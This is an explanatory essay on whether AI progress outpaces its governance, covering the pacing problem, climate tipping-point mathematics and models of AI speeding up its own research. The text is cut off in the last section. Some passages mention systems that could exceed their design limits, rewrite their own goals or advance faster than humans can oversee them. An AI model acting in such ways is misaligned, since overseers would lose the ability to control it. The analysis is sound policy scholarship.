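# Is AI Progress Outrunning Its Governance, and How Can We Tell When a Critical Threshold Has Been Reached?

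## What is being compared, and four meanings of threshold

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, while other industry executives objected, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Governments also disagreed. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that by the end of November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted an international agreement to keep AI under human control, whereas US President Donald Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails.

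Much of this dispute depends on the claim that AI is improving faster than governance can follow. Governance covers the laws, regulators, international agreements and company rules that constrain how people build and use AI. The claim is hard to settle, partly because capability and governance have no common scale, and partly because people who warn of a critical threshold mean at least four different things by it.

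### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the legal scholar Gary Marchant recalls discussions around 2006 in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, measures technical progress in months and policy progress in years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a full day to say hello. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes four years in which AI models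 went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The claim combines two others, that technology has sped up and that lawmaking has slowed down, and either could be true alone. Marchant argues for both in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Allenby and Herkert, and presents evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts have all taken longer to react in recent decades. He also blames legislators for writing statutes as if circumstances would not change. For example, the US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically.

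In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty that faster legislatures would not remove. Early in a technology's life, a government could still redirect it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but people have invested in the technology and arranged their work around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would still not know, at the early stage, what to put in it. Collingridge therefore advised staying able to change course rather than trying to predict better. He recommended keeping several technical options alive, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing designs that tolerate error.

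The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to air pollution and other environmental hazards, where regulators began late and then caught up. Manufacturers, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. Regulators could catch up because the pollutants were familiar even if the engines were new, so the necessary knowledge was available early, even when political will was lacking. The article counts catching up as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. It also lists the kinds of risk that societies have handled worst, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits AI well.

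### Level, speed and acceleration

Judging whether AI is outrunning governance requires a measure of AI progress. The basic one is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which researchers give to many models to compare them. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time. Early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum, and at either extreme the scores don't separate better models from worse ones.

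Two other measures are meant to get round this. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced, is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take skilled people ten hours, however long the model itself spends on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A statistical procedure estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's capability together, much as one might rank students who had sat different but overlapping exams. The size of an ECI point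 is set by convention.

Even when people agree on a measure, "faster" can mean several things. Level is how capable models are now, speed is how quickly the level rises, and acceleration is a change in the speed. Suppose that the time horizon is one hour and doubles every six months. It will be four hours after a year and sixteen after two. Progress is accelerating if we count hours, since the gain is three in the first year and twelve in the second, but steady if we count doublings, since there are two each year. Both descriptions are correct, but counting doublings is the stricter test, because AI then accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter.

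Governance has no comparable measure. Counting rules would be misleading because many have no clear means of enforcement. Marchant and a colleague collected 634 "soft law" programmes for AI, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and other measures that no court directly enforces, and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. A country could likewise go from one AI statute to four without constraining anyone.

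Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because this treats each as being at a measurable stage of progress. Many inventions, such as her example of the electric can opener, require no legal change. She identifies four kinds of legal problem that a new technology can cause. It may need a special law, or it may be unclear how an existing law applies to it (lawyers once asked whether data stored in a computer counted as "writing"). An existing rule may also cover too much or too little, or the reason for having it may have disappeared. A legal system can handle one of these problems well and another badly, so an average across the four would not mean much.

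Official warnings about AI tend to mix claims about speed with claims about level. In a November 2026 letter, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister that it believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". This compares two speeds, one of which nobody can measure. In the same letter, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also said there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is a claim about level, which researchers can test directly by trying the techniques on stronger models, and it would matter even if progress were slow.

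### Warning time and response time

Capability and governance can be compared in terms of time, which avoids having to decide how many statutes equal one doubling of the time horizon. Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a threshold and the crossing, and it is negative if the sign comes after the crossing. Response time is the time between recognising a problem and having an enforced measure against it. If the warning time is 12 months and the response time is 30, the measure arrives 18 months after the crossing.

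This also gives speed and acceleration a definite role. In an invented case, the danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and the first usable sign appears at 10 hours. The horizon must double twice to get from 10 to 40 hours, so a doubling time of six months gives the 12 months of warning in the example. When the measure comes into force, 18 months after the crossing, the horizon has doubled three more times, to 320 hours. If the doubling time falls to three months, the warning shrinks to six months and the measure is 24 months late, even though the legislators work as fast as before.

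The same calculation shows how early the sign would have to come. If a response takes 30 months, the length of task that models can manage doubles five times in that period at the slower pace, so legislators would have to act when models managed tasks of an hour and a quarter. At the faster pace it doubles ten times, and they would have to act when models could do little more than two minutes' work. Hardly anyone would vote for a costly law on that evidence. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, because the faster the technology moves, the earlier legislators have to act and the weaker their evidence is.

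To close such a gap, governments can shorten the response, for instance by giving a regulator its powers before it needs them, or developers can lengthen the warning by slowing down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for the second, saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. In the invented case, slowing down would close the gap by itself only if the doubling time went from six months to fifteen. One of Amodei's later proposals, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. Each wait would add two or three months of warning.

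Climate scientists have used the same comparison. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, define an emergency as risk multiplied by urgency:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of a bad outcome and D is the damage it would do. Urgency is the reaction time τ divided by T, the time left in which to intervene. When τ / T exceeds 1, they write, "we have lost control". In the invented case, τ / T is 30 / 12, or 2.5. For the climate, they thought the time left might already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. They still saw a point in acting, because people could influence how fast the damage built up.

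Applying the climate formula to AI requires caution for two reasons. First, T is known only if somebody knows where the threshold lies, and for AI that is usually in dispute. Second, the subtraction assumes that the response starts on the day the sign appears. If officials spend a year arguing about whether the sign is real, the measure will come a year later.

### Four things that people call a threshold

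How much a delay of 18 months matters depends on what was crossed.

A policy threshold is a line that a company or government sets in advance, committing to take stated measures once a model crosses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause but sets out principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams, his proposals include mandatory safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further. According to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Because people choose the line, they can set it low enough to leave room to respond, but they can also move it when it becomes inconvenient. The line provides no warning by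 itself, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned at the same meeting as Gao that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

A policy threshold need not coincide with any change in the thing it governs. A rule that takes effect at a 40-hour time horizon does not imply that models behave differently at 41 hours. Shwom, Adams and colleagues complain that talk of climate tipping points encourages people to confuse temperature targets, which serve as policy benchmarks, with properties of the climate system.

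A breakpoint is a date at which the slope of a measured trend changes. Amodei claimed there had been one when he wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. A trend can have a breakpoint on one scale but not on another, as with the hours and doublings above. Its warning time is usually negative, because analysts need data from after the change to detect it. A breakpoint may still be a useful sign of something else to come.

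Many people in the field most fear feedback that sustains itself. AI already helps to build AI, but people still supply ideas, decisions and corrections. The threshold in this sense would be the stage at which AI kept improving without them. The British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), used "tipping point" this way, for AI that can improve itself without human direction. AP quoted Burnham as telling Parliament the same day that the world was at the point where AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". That is a different claim, because AI can do great harm without any such feedback, and the feedback could run for some time before it harmed anyone.

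A point of no return is the time after which people are no longer able or willing to do what it would take to prevent or undo an outcome. It depends as much on the people responding as on the system. The European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action* uses the term for the latest year in which the world could begin strong emission cuts and still avoid a given amount of warming. For a limit of 2°C, it puts that year at 2035. The deadline comes before the warming, so it can pass without any visible change. For technologies, a common route to such a point is lock-in, where a technology stays in use because switching has become too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists.

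An imaginary company could cross any one of the four thresholds without crossing the others. Its rules require stronger security once a model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours. If a model gets there on the old trend, while people run the research and can still withdraw the model, the company has crossed only a policy threshold. If its best model is instead at 20 hours and the company buys enough chips to halve its doubling time, the trend has a breakpoint, but no rule applies yet, people still do the research, and they could return the chips. The company's AI systems might also take over the research entirely while progress continued at the old rate. The feedback would then be self-sustaining without a breakpoint in the trend, even if models were still below 40 hours and people could still switch the systems off. If the company published the weights of its 20-hour model, the numbers that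 anyone with enough computing power needs to run it, nobody could recall the copies, even though the model was below the 40-hour limit, the trend was unchanged and people were still in charge of the research.

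## Tipping points in nature and how far the comparison holds

Burnham told Parliament that AI had brought the world to a tipping point, a term that climate scientists and ecologists have spent two decades trying to define precisely. *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a critical threshold at which a tiny disturbance can change the state or development of a whole system. The usual cause is a feedback that reinforces itself. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. The paper warned that society "may be lulled into a false sense of security by smooth projections".

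If AI progress had a tipping point of this kind, a steady trend would be poor evidence of safety. Climate scientists also have methods for detecting tipping points in advance, and a government with little warning time would want the same for AI.

### A system with two resting states

The simplest equation that behaves this way is

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and h is the outside pressure on it. When h is 0, dx/dt is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1, so a system at any of these values stays there. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because a system pushed slightly away from either one returns to it. The state at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys.

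Suppose the system starts at x = −1 and h rises slowly. By h = 0.288, three-quarters of the way to the threshold, the resting state has moved only from −1 to −0.8. Meanwhile, the ridge moves down toward it. At about h = 0.385, the two merge near x = −0.58 and disappear, and the system climbs to about 1.15, the only resting state left.

Lowering h a little does not bring the system back. At h = 0.38 the old resting state exists again, but the system is now on the other side of the ridge and stays near 1.15. Even when h returns to its starting value of 0, the system settles at 1 rather than −1. The upper state vanishes and the system drops back only when h falls below about −0.385. Mathematicians call this dependence on the path taken hysteresis. In this model, h must change twice as much to undo the shift as it did to cause it.

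A system that has crossed the threshold can still recover if the pressure is reversed soon enough. Suppose h jumps from 0 to 0.4, just above the threshold, while the system is at −1. The system moves slowly through the region where the resting state used to be and takes about 17 units of time to reach x = 0. If h returns to 0 before then, the system goes back to −1. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes similar long delays in climate models and notes that they leave time to reverse the pressure, but nobody can predict how long they will last.

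### Why the warning signs grow late

In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out a way to detect such a threshold without knowing where it lies, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. It depends on the system's response to small disturbances. If d is a small displacement from the resting state x, the equation above becomes approximately

dd/dt = −(3x² − 1) × d

The displacement shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1. This recovery rate falls from 2 at the start to zero at the threshold, so the system takes longer and longer to recover from each disturbance. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

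Researchers can't push an ocean current to see how quickly it recovers, but weather and other random influences disturb it all the time. If it recovers slowly, the effects of these disturbances accumulate. Its fluctuations get larger (higher variance), and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). For a constant level of random disturbance, variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. The next table shows the model from its starting point to just short of the threshold.

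| Pressure h | Share of the way to the threshold | Resting state x | Recovery rate | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1.0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.171 | 44% | −0.9 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| 0.288 | 75% | −0.8 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| 0.357 | 93% | −0.7 | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| 0.384 | 99.8% | −0.6 | 0.08 | 25 |

Most of the increase in variance comes near the threshold. If the pressure rose steadily and took 100 months to reach the threshold, the variance would double only after about 71 months. An analyst who needed a doubling to rule out chance would have at most 29 months of warning, slightly less than the 30-month response time in the invented case above. The actual warning would be shorter, because estimating variance takes a run of measurements and most of them would date from before the doubling.

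The calculation also assumes that the pressure changes slowly enough for the system to stay near its resting state. Lohmann simulated 10,000 runs of a similar model in which the pressure rose quickly through the threshold. Across all the runs, variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only just before the jump, long after the pressure had passed the threshold. The signal was much weaker in a single run, which is all that anyone has of the real climate.

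### Tipping by level, by noise and by speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip: pressure passing a critical level, noise, and the rate of change.

In tipping by noise, a random disturbance carries the system over the ridge while the resting state still exists. In the model above, the ridge is one unit from the resting state at h = 0 but only about a quarter of a unit away at h = 0.357, so smaller shocks are enough. If h stays constant, the system can still tip by chance, but its recovery rate does not change beforehand, so there is no slowing down to detect.

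In tipping by rate, the pressure may never reach a dangerous level, but it changes too fast for the system to keep up. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate this with the equation

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where μ is a fixed positive number and λ increases at a constant speed r. For any fixed λ there is a stable resting state, and the ridge is always the same distance from it. No value of λ is dangerous in itself, then, but as λ increases the resting state moves and the system has to follow. Measuring the system's position from the moving midpoint between the resting state and the ridge (y = x + λ) turns the equation into dy/dt = y² − μ + r, which has a resting state only if r is no greater than μ. With μ = 1 and r = 0.5, the system trails about 0.29 behind its resting state and stays there. Above r = 1 it falls further and further behind, crosses the ridge and never comes back.

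Under a simpler rule, the lag is roughly the speed at which the resting state moves divided by the recovery rate, and the system tips if the lag exceeds a certain distance, the tipping radius. This rule can greatly overestimate the critical speed. If the radius is the full distance to the ridge, the rule gives a critical speed of 4 in this example, but the true value is 1, because the pull towards the resting state weakens as the system falls behind.

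Ashwin and colleagues found the same behaviour in a very simple model of the Earth's temperature. They changed the model's settings from the same starting values to the same final values at different speeds. When the constant that sets the speed was 0.18 per year, the temperature wobbled and recovered, but at 0.19 it ran away. The usual warning signals may fail here too, since tipping by rate does not require a loss of stability. Ashwin and colleagues expect the signals to work in some special cases, including steady drift like that in the equation above.

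Tipping by rate is the closest match in this literature to the pacing problem. The moving resting state corresponds to the rules that would suit current technology, the system to the rules in force, and the recovery rate to how quickly institutions close the gap between them. In the simple version, the length of the delay does not depend on how fast the technology changes. If institutions need 30 months to catch up, the rules in force always suit the technology of 30 months ago, but the faster the technology changes, the more it will have changed in those 30 months.

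Lag alone does not make a system tip. Legislators were decades late with air pollution and still caught up, so the tipping radius was large. For AI, the radius is how out of date the rules can become before something fails that later rules cannot repair, and nobody has measured it. Following Collingridge's advice to prefer designs that tolerate error would widen the radius, which is a third option besides slowing the technology and speeding up the response. It is also unclear whether the pull to catch up weakens as the rules fall further behind, as it does in the equation. A visible crisis might make a legislature work faster, but a regulator that no longer understands the industry might work more slowly.

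### What happened when researchers tried to date a collapse

Researchers have applied these methods most ambitiously to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water at depth. The currents carry salty water north, where it becomes dense enough to sink, and the sinking keeps the currents going. If meltwater dilutes the salty water, the currents weaken and carry less salt north, which weakens them further.

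Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to predict when the circulation would tip. Continuous measurements of it go back only to 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. They assumed that the system was approaching the same kind of threshold as the one at h = 0.385, and that the pressure had risen at a constant rate since 1924. Variance and autocorrelation both left their normal range around 1970. But each value averages 25 years on either side, so nobody could have calculated the 1970 values before about 1995.

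Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would reach its threshold in 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, relying on climate models, had judged a collapse this century very unlikely. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also calculated when a warning would be usable. In 50-year windows of data, the rise in variance becomes reliably detectable about 60 years before the critical date. In about the last 20 years before that date, a random shock would probably tip the system early, making the predicted date meaningless.

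The 95% range covers only the uncertainty that remains if the assumptions are right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's April 2023 preprint gave an estimate of 2057 and a range of 2034 to 2128. The choice of stand-in for the circulation matters far more. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, as some earlier researchers had done, the estimate moved to 2123 and the range to 2075–2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because the result fitted other estimates of the circulation better. But this single step in preparing the data moved the date by more than half a century, which is further ahead than most governments plan.

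A year later Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that nobody could predict such dates robustly from past observations. They questioned the assumptions behind extrapolating the trend, and whether a single series of measurements represents a whole circulation. They also noted that ships and instruments covered the oceans very unevenly over 150 years, and that filling the gaps can change the statistics used as warning signs. They hold that their objection stands even if the circulation is approaching a tipping point. Co-author Niklas Boers concluded that such large uncertainties call for more caution than a precise date would.

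The evidence that the circulation is losing stability is stronger than the evidence for when it will tip, though still disputed. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports critical slowing down in the eastern North Atlantic in observations and in climate models. The models match the observations only when they are run with more warming than the Paris Agreement's limit, which suggests that they make the circulation too stable. Lohmann is more sceptical. In observations, variability rises in some regions and falls in neighbouring ones, and in several climate models the strength of the circulation, the obvious thing to measure, shows no warning signal before a collapse.

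Even in a simulation, detecting an early warning can take centuries of data. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Some researchers have therefore turned from general statistics to the physical mechanism. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of data was analysed. It proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, an amount that reaches a minimum before the collapse. In a later simulation, reported in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra,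 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Such a jump would be easy to detect, but so far it has preceded a collapse only in a simulation.

The Global Tipping Points Report of 2025 concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point, but only after warming had exceeded it. The report put the tipping point at about 1.2°C of warming, and the world had by then warmed by about 1.4°C.

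### False alarms and well-chosen examples

Much of the early confidence in warning signals came from studies of transitions that had already happened. For instance, *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an "excellent prediction" of the end of the ice-free "greenhouse" climate 34 million years ago, based on Pacific sediments. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explain why such successes are weaker evidence than they seem.

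The fallacy gets its name from courtrooms. In a 1968 California case, an expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But several people in a population of millions may match, so the small number is not the chance that the accused is innocent. Someone who searches the historical record for sudden transitions makes a similar mistake, because some of them happened by chance and can still seem to follow warning signs.

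Boettiger and Hastings tested this with simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a certain level. They kept all the conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but the population still collapsed by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. In the data from just before these collapses, many runs showed variance and autocorrelation rising more strongly than in otherwise identical runs that survived. A population on its way to a chance collapse must make a quick series of steps in the same direction, which looks like slowing down in these statistics. The signal would have been useless as a forecast, because at that moment the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

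They recommend running the same experiment many times, in a laboratory or in whole lakes, and counting the alarms in the cases that did not tip. Ecologists have also questioned how common thresholds are. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which threshold-like responses to small changes in conditions were rarely detectable. One possible reason is that ecosystems vary from place to place and adapt, so a change that would tip a uniform system produces a gradual response.

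Lohmann raises a problem that better statistics would not solve. Critical slowing down is attractive because it is supposed to work without a detailed model of the system, but without such a model, researchers cannot tell whether a collapse or a minor rearrangement will follow. Lohmann still thinks warning signals are useful as one of several kinds of evidence, provided that data, theory and models agree.

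### Whether the term helps policy

In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that the concept of a tipping point has problems both as science and as a guide to policy. Researchers now apply it to ocean currents, migration, electric cars and food waste, which have little in common. Even the climate examples differ. The loss of an ice sheet reinforces itself and is irreversible but takes centuries, while Arctic summer sea ice, one of the original examples, shrinks roughly in proportion to warming.

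Some natural systems may not have a single tipping point to find. One review put the threshold for the Atlantic circulation somewhere between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming. More research might narrow that range, but in at least some climate models the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions, so no single temperature separates safety from collapse in those models.

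As for urgency, Kopp and colleagues argue that fear attracts attention without leading to action, and that people respond better to threats that are near and fairly certain. Governments tend to act after visible events such as floods, and a tipping point is hard to see even while it is happening. A false alarm would also make people take later warnings less seriously, for example if they believe that catastrophe begins at 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens when the world passes it. As a practical test, Kopp and colleagues ask what anyone would do differently if, and only if, they knew that a tipping point was close. For most climate tipping points, they find few answers beyond cutting emissions faster, which is worth doing anyway.

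The evidence on communication is weaker than the evidence on definitions, and Kopp and colleagues present much of it as hypotheses to test. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from people who read about gradual change in how controllable they thought the climate was. This result counts equally against the hope that the term motivates people to act and the fear that it stops them from acting.

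Supporters of the term have partly answered the objection about definitions by loosening their own. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) requires only that change becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold and has substantial effects, and it expressly allows tipping points that are gradual or reversible. This definition fits more of the examples, but it loses some of the precision that made the idea useful for prediction. It is harder to dismiss the original argument from 2008 that planners who use only smooth projections will leave out abrupt changes, whatever those changes are called. Kopp and colleagues would still consider such outcomes, as potential surprises of unknown likelihood, and cite coastal planners who already allow for rapid ice loss without knowing its threshold. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to prepare for than their titles suggest.

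### What carries over to AI

Early-warning signals depend on a system having a resting state to which it returns after a disturbance, and AI capabilities have none. They have been rising for as long as anyone has measured them, and when one model sets a record, later models don't fall back to the earlier level. An analyst could subtract the trend and study what remains, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did with global warming. But they subtracted warming because it obscured what they wanted to measure, whereas the trend in AI capabilities is itself the subject of study. What remained would also depend largely on the curve the analyst chose to represent the trend.

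The record of AI progress is also much too short. According to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for variance, detecting that a recovery rate has halved takes a record roughly 100 times as long as the original recovery time. Their Atlantic data imply a recovery time of about four months, so a few decades of data are enough. If disturbances to AI progress, such as a chip shortage, fade in about six months, an analyst would need about 50 years of measurements on the same scale. Benchmarks rarely stay useful for more than a few years.

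Although a company can train the same model twice, nobody can run the AI industry a thousand times to count how often an alarm is false. Researchers could instead compare AI with earlier technologies that suddenly transformed society, but unless they include technologies that looked similar and didn't transform it, they risk the prosecutor's fallacy. Here, that would mean assuming that because transformative technologies showed certain signs, a technology with those signs will probably be transformative.

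People's reactions also weaken the comparison with nature. A forecast of collapse can change emissions, but not how seawater responds to them. In AI, the people who hear the warning also build, fund and regulate the systems. A convincing warning might lead them to slow down, so that the threshold is never reached and the forecast seems wrong. It might equally lead a rival to speed up, believing that success is close. The first scholarly work on tipping points was about people. In the 1950s and 1970s, Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling studied American neighbourhoods that white residents left once the share of non-white residents passed some level. Kopp and colleagues note that later evidence has put even this model in dispute.

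These differences rule out using variance or autocorrelation to date a tipping point in AI, but there could still be one. The cubic model needs only a feedback strong enough to take over and a slower force that normally holds it back, and either could exist in AI research. If both do, a constant doubling time would be weak evidence that nothing is about to change, just as x moved by only 0.2 while the pressure covered three-quarters of the distance to the tipping point. Reversing the change could also take far more than preventing it. But the model cannot show that such a feedback exists, and a smooth trend would also appear if there were no threshold.

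The idea of tipping by rate applies best to AI governance, because it doesn't require data whose statistical properties stay constant over time. It also makes the general worry about speed more specific, since people can try to estimate how long institutions take to catch up and how far behind they can fall before the damage is permanent.

The Atlantic studies also suggest looking for a warning in the feedback itself. Van Westen and colleagues found a more useful warning by measuring part of that feedback, the fresh water that the currents carry, than by waiting for the fluctuations to grow. For AI, the corresponding measurements are how much AI speeds up research and whether each improvement is enough to bring about the next.

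## Models of AI speeding up its own development

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this explosion might not happen, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In most models of the process, the outcome depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

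AI can speed up its own development by improving AI software, meaning the training methods, data and code that determine how much computing power a given level of performance requires. If the software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. If those copies do AI research, the company gets twice as much research each month and finds the next improvement sooner. Better chips would also help, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on software because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

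### The threshold at r = 1

The returns to research, r, describe how quickly research gets harder. They are the number of times that software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research that anyone has done so far. With both quantities starting at 1,

A = S^r

where A is efficiency and S is cumulative effort. To double A, researchers must multiply S by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

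Now suppose that AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the amount of research per month. The time a doubling takes is the research it needs divided by the research per month, so each one takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 this factor is 1 and the doubling time never changes. Above 1 the doublings get faster without any help from outside, and below 1 they get slower. The next table gives the length of each doubling in months when the first takes 12.

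| r | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 57 |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 110 months. The first ten take 75 months and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Legislators who began a 30-month response at that point would finish five months before the end of the 110-month period.

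In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that the equation produces infinite software efficiency only because it unrealistically assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. In practice, someone has to design, train and test the next system first. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate, settle at a fast but steady growth rate, and plateau much later. That could still be dangerous, because at ten times the human pace, a year would bring a decade of progress.

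### Acceleration with r below 1

Progress can speed up a great deal without being self-sustaining. In the case with r = 0.8, the second doubling should take 14.3 months. Suppose that, just as it begins, new tools triple the amount of research the AI systems do each month. The doubling takes only 4.8 months, so the observed doubling time falls from 12 months to less than five. The next five doublings take 5.7, 6.7, 8.0, 9.5 and 11.3 months, and the one after that takes more than 13. For almost four years, while efficiency rises 64-fold, progress is faster than before the tools arrived, even though each doubling after the first takes longer than the one before.

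A doubling of the pace, such as METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026, is therefore compatible with r above or below 1. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether later doublings keep getting shorter when the company adds no more staff or chips, which is hard when r is close to 1. With r = 1.05, the first three doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months, and with r = 0.95 they take 12, 12.4 and 12.9 months. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are too rough to distinguish cases this close together, even though they end very differently.

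*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares how much of an improvement's benefit to later research carries over into the next model with how much harder the improvement makes further progress. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In Burtsev's basic model, a company can move faster by hiring more people or buying more chips without changing this number, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether the number has passed 1.

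In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number never reaches 1, yet the feedback brings forward human-level AI by about 3 years out of 24 and a much more capable system by about 22 years out of 96. In another, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches human level, with no obvious take-off. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

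The feedback may also stop because AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. If low-level code already runs chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at most double that efficiency. Even when a part can be improved without limit, further improvements stop mattering once it uses very little computing power. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total.

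### Estimates of r and of algorithmic progress

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, meaning that each year developers need a third of the previous year's computing power to reach the same capability. They assume research effort also triples every year, because staff numbers and chips at the leading companies have each grown at roughly that rate. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

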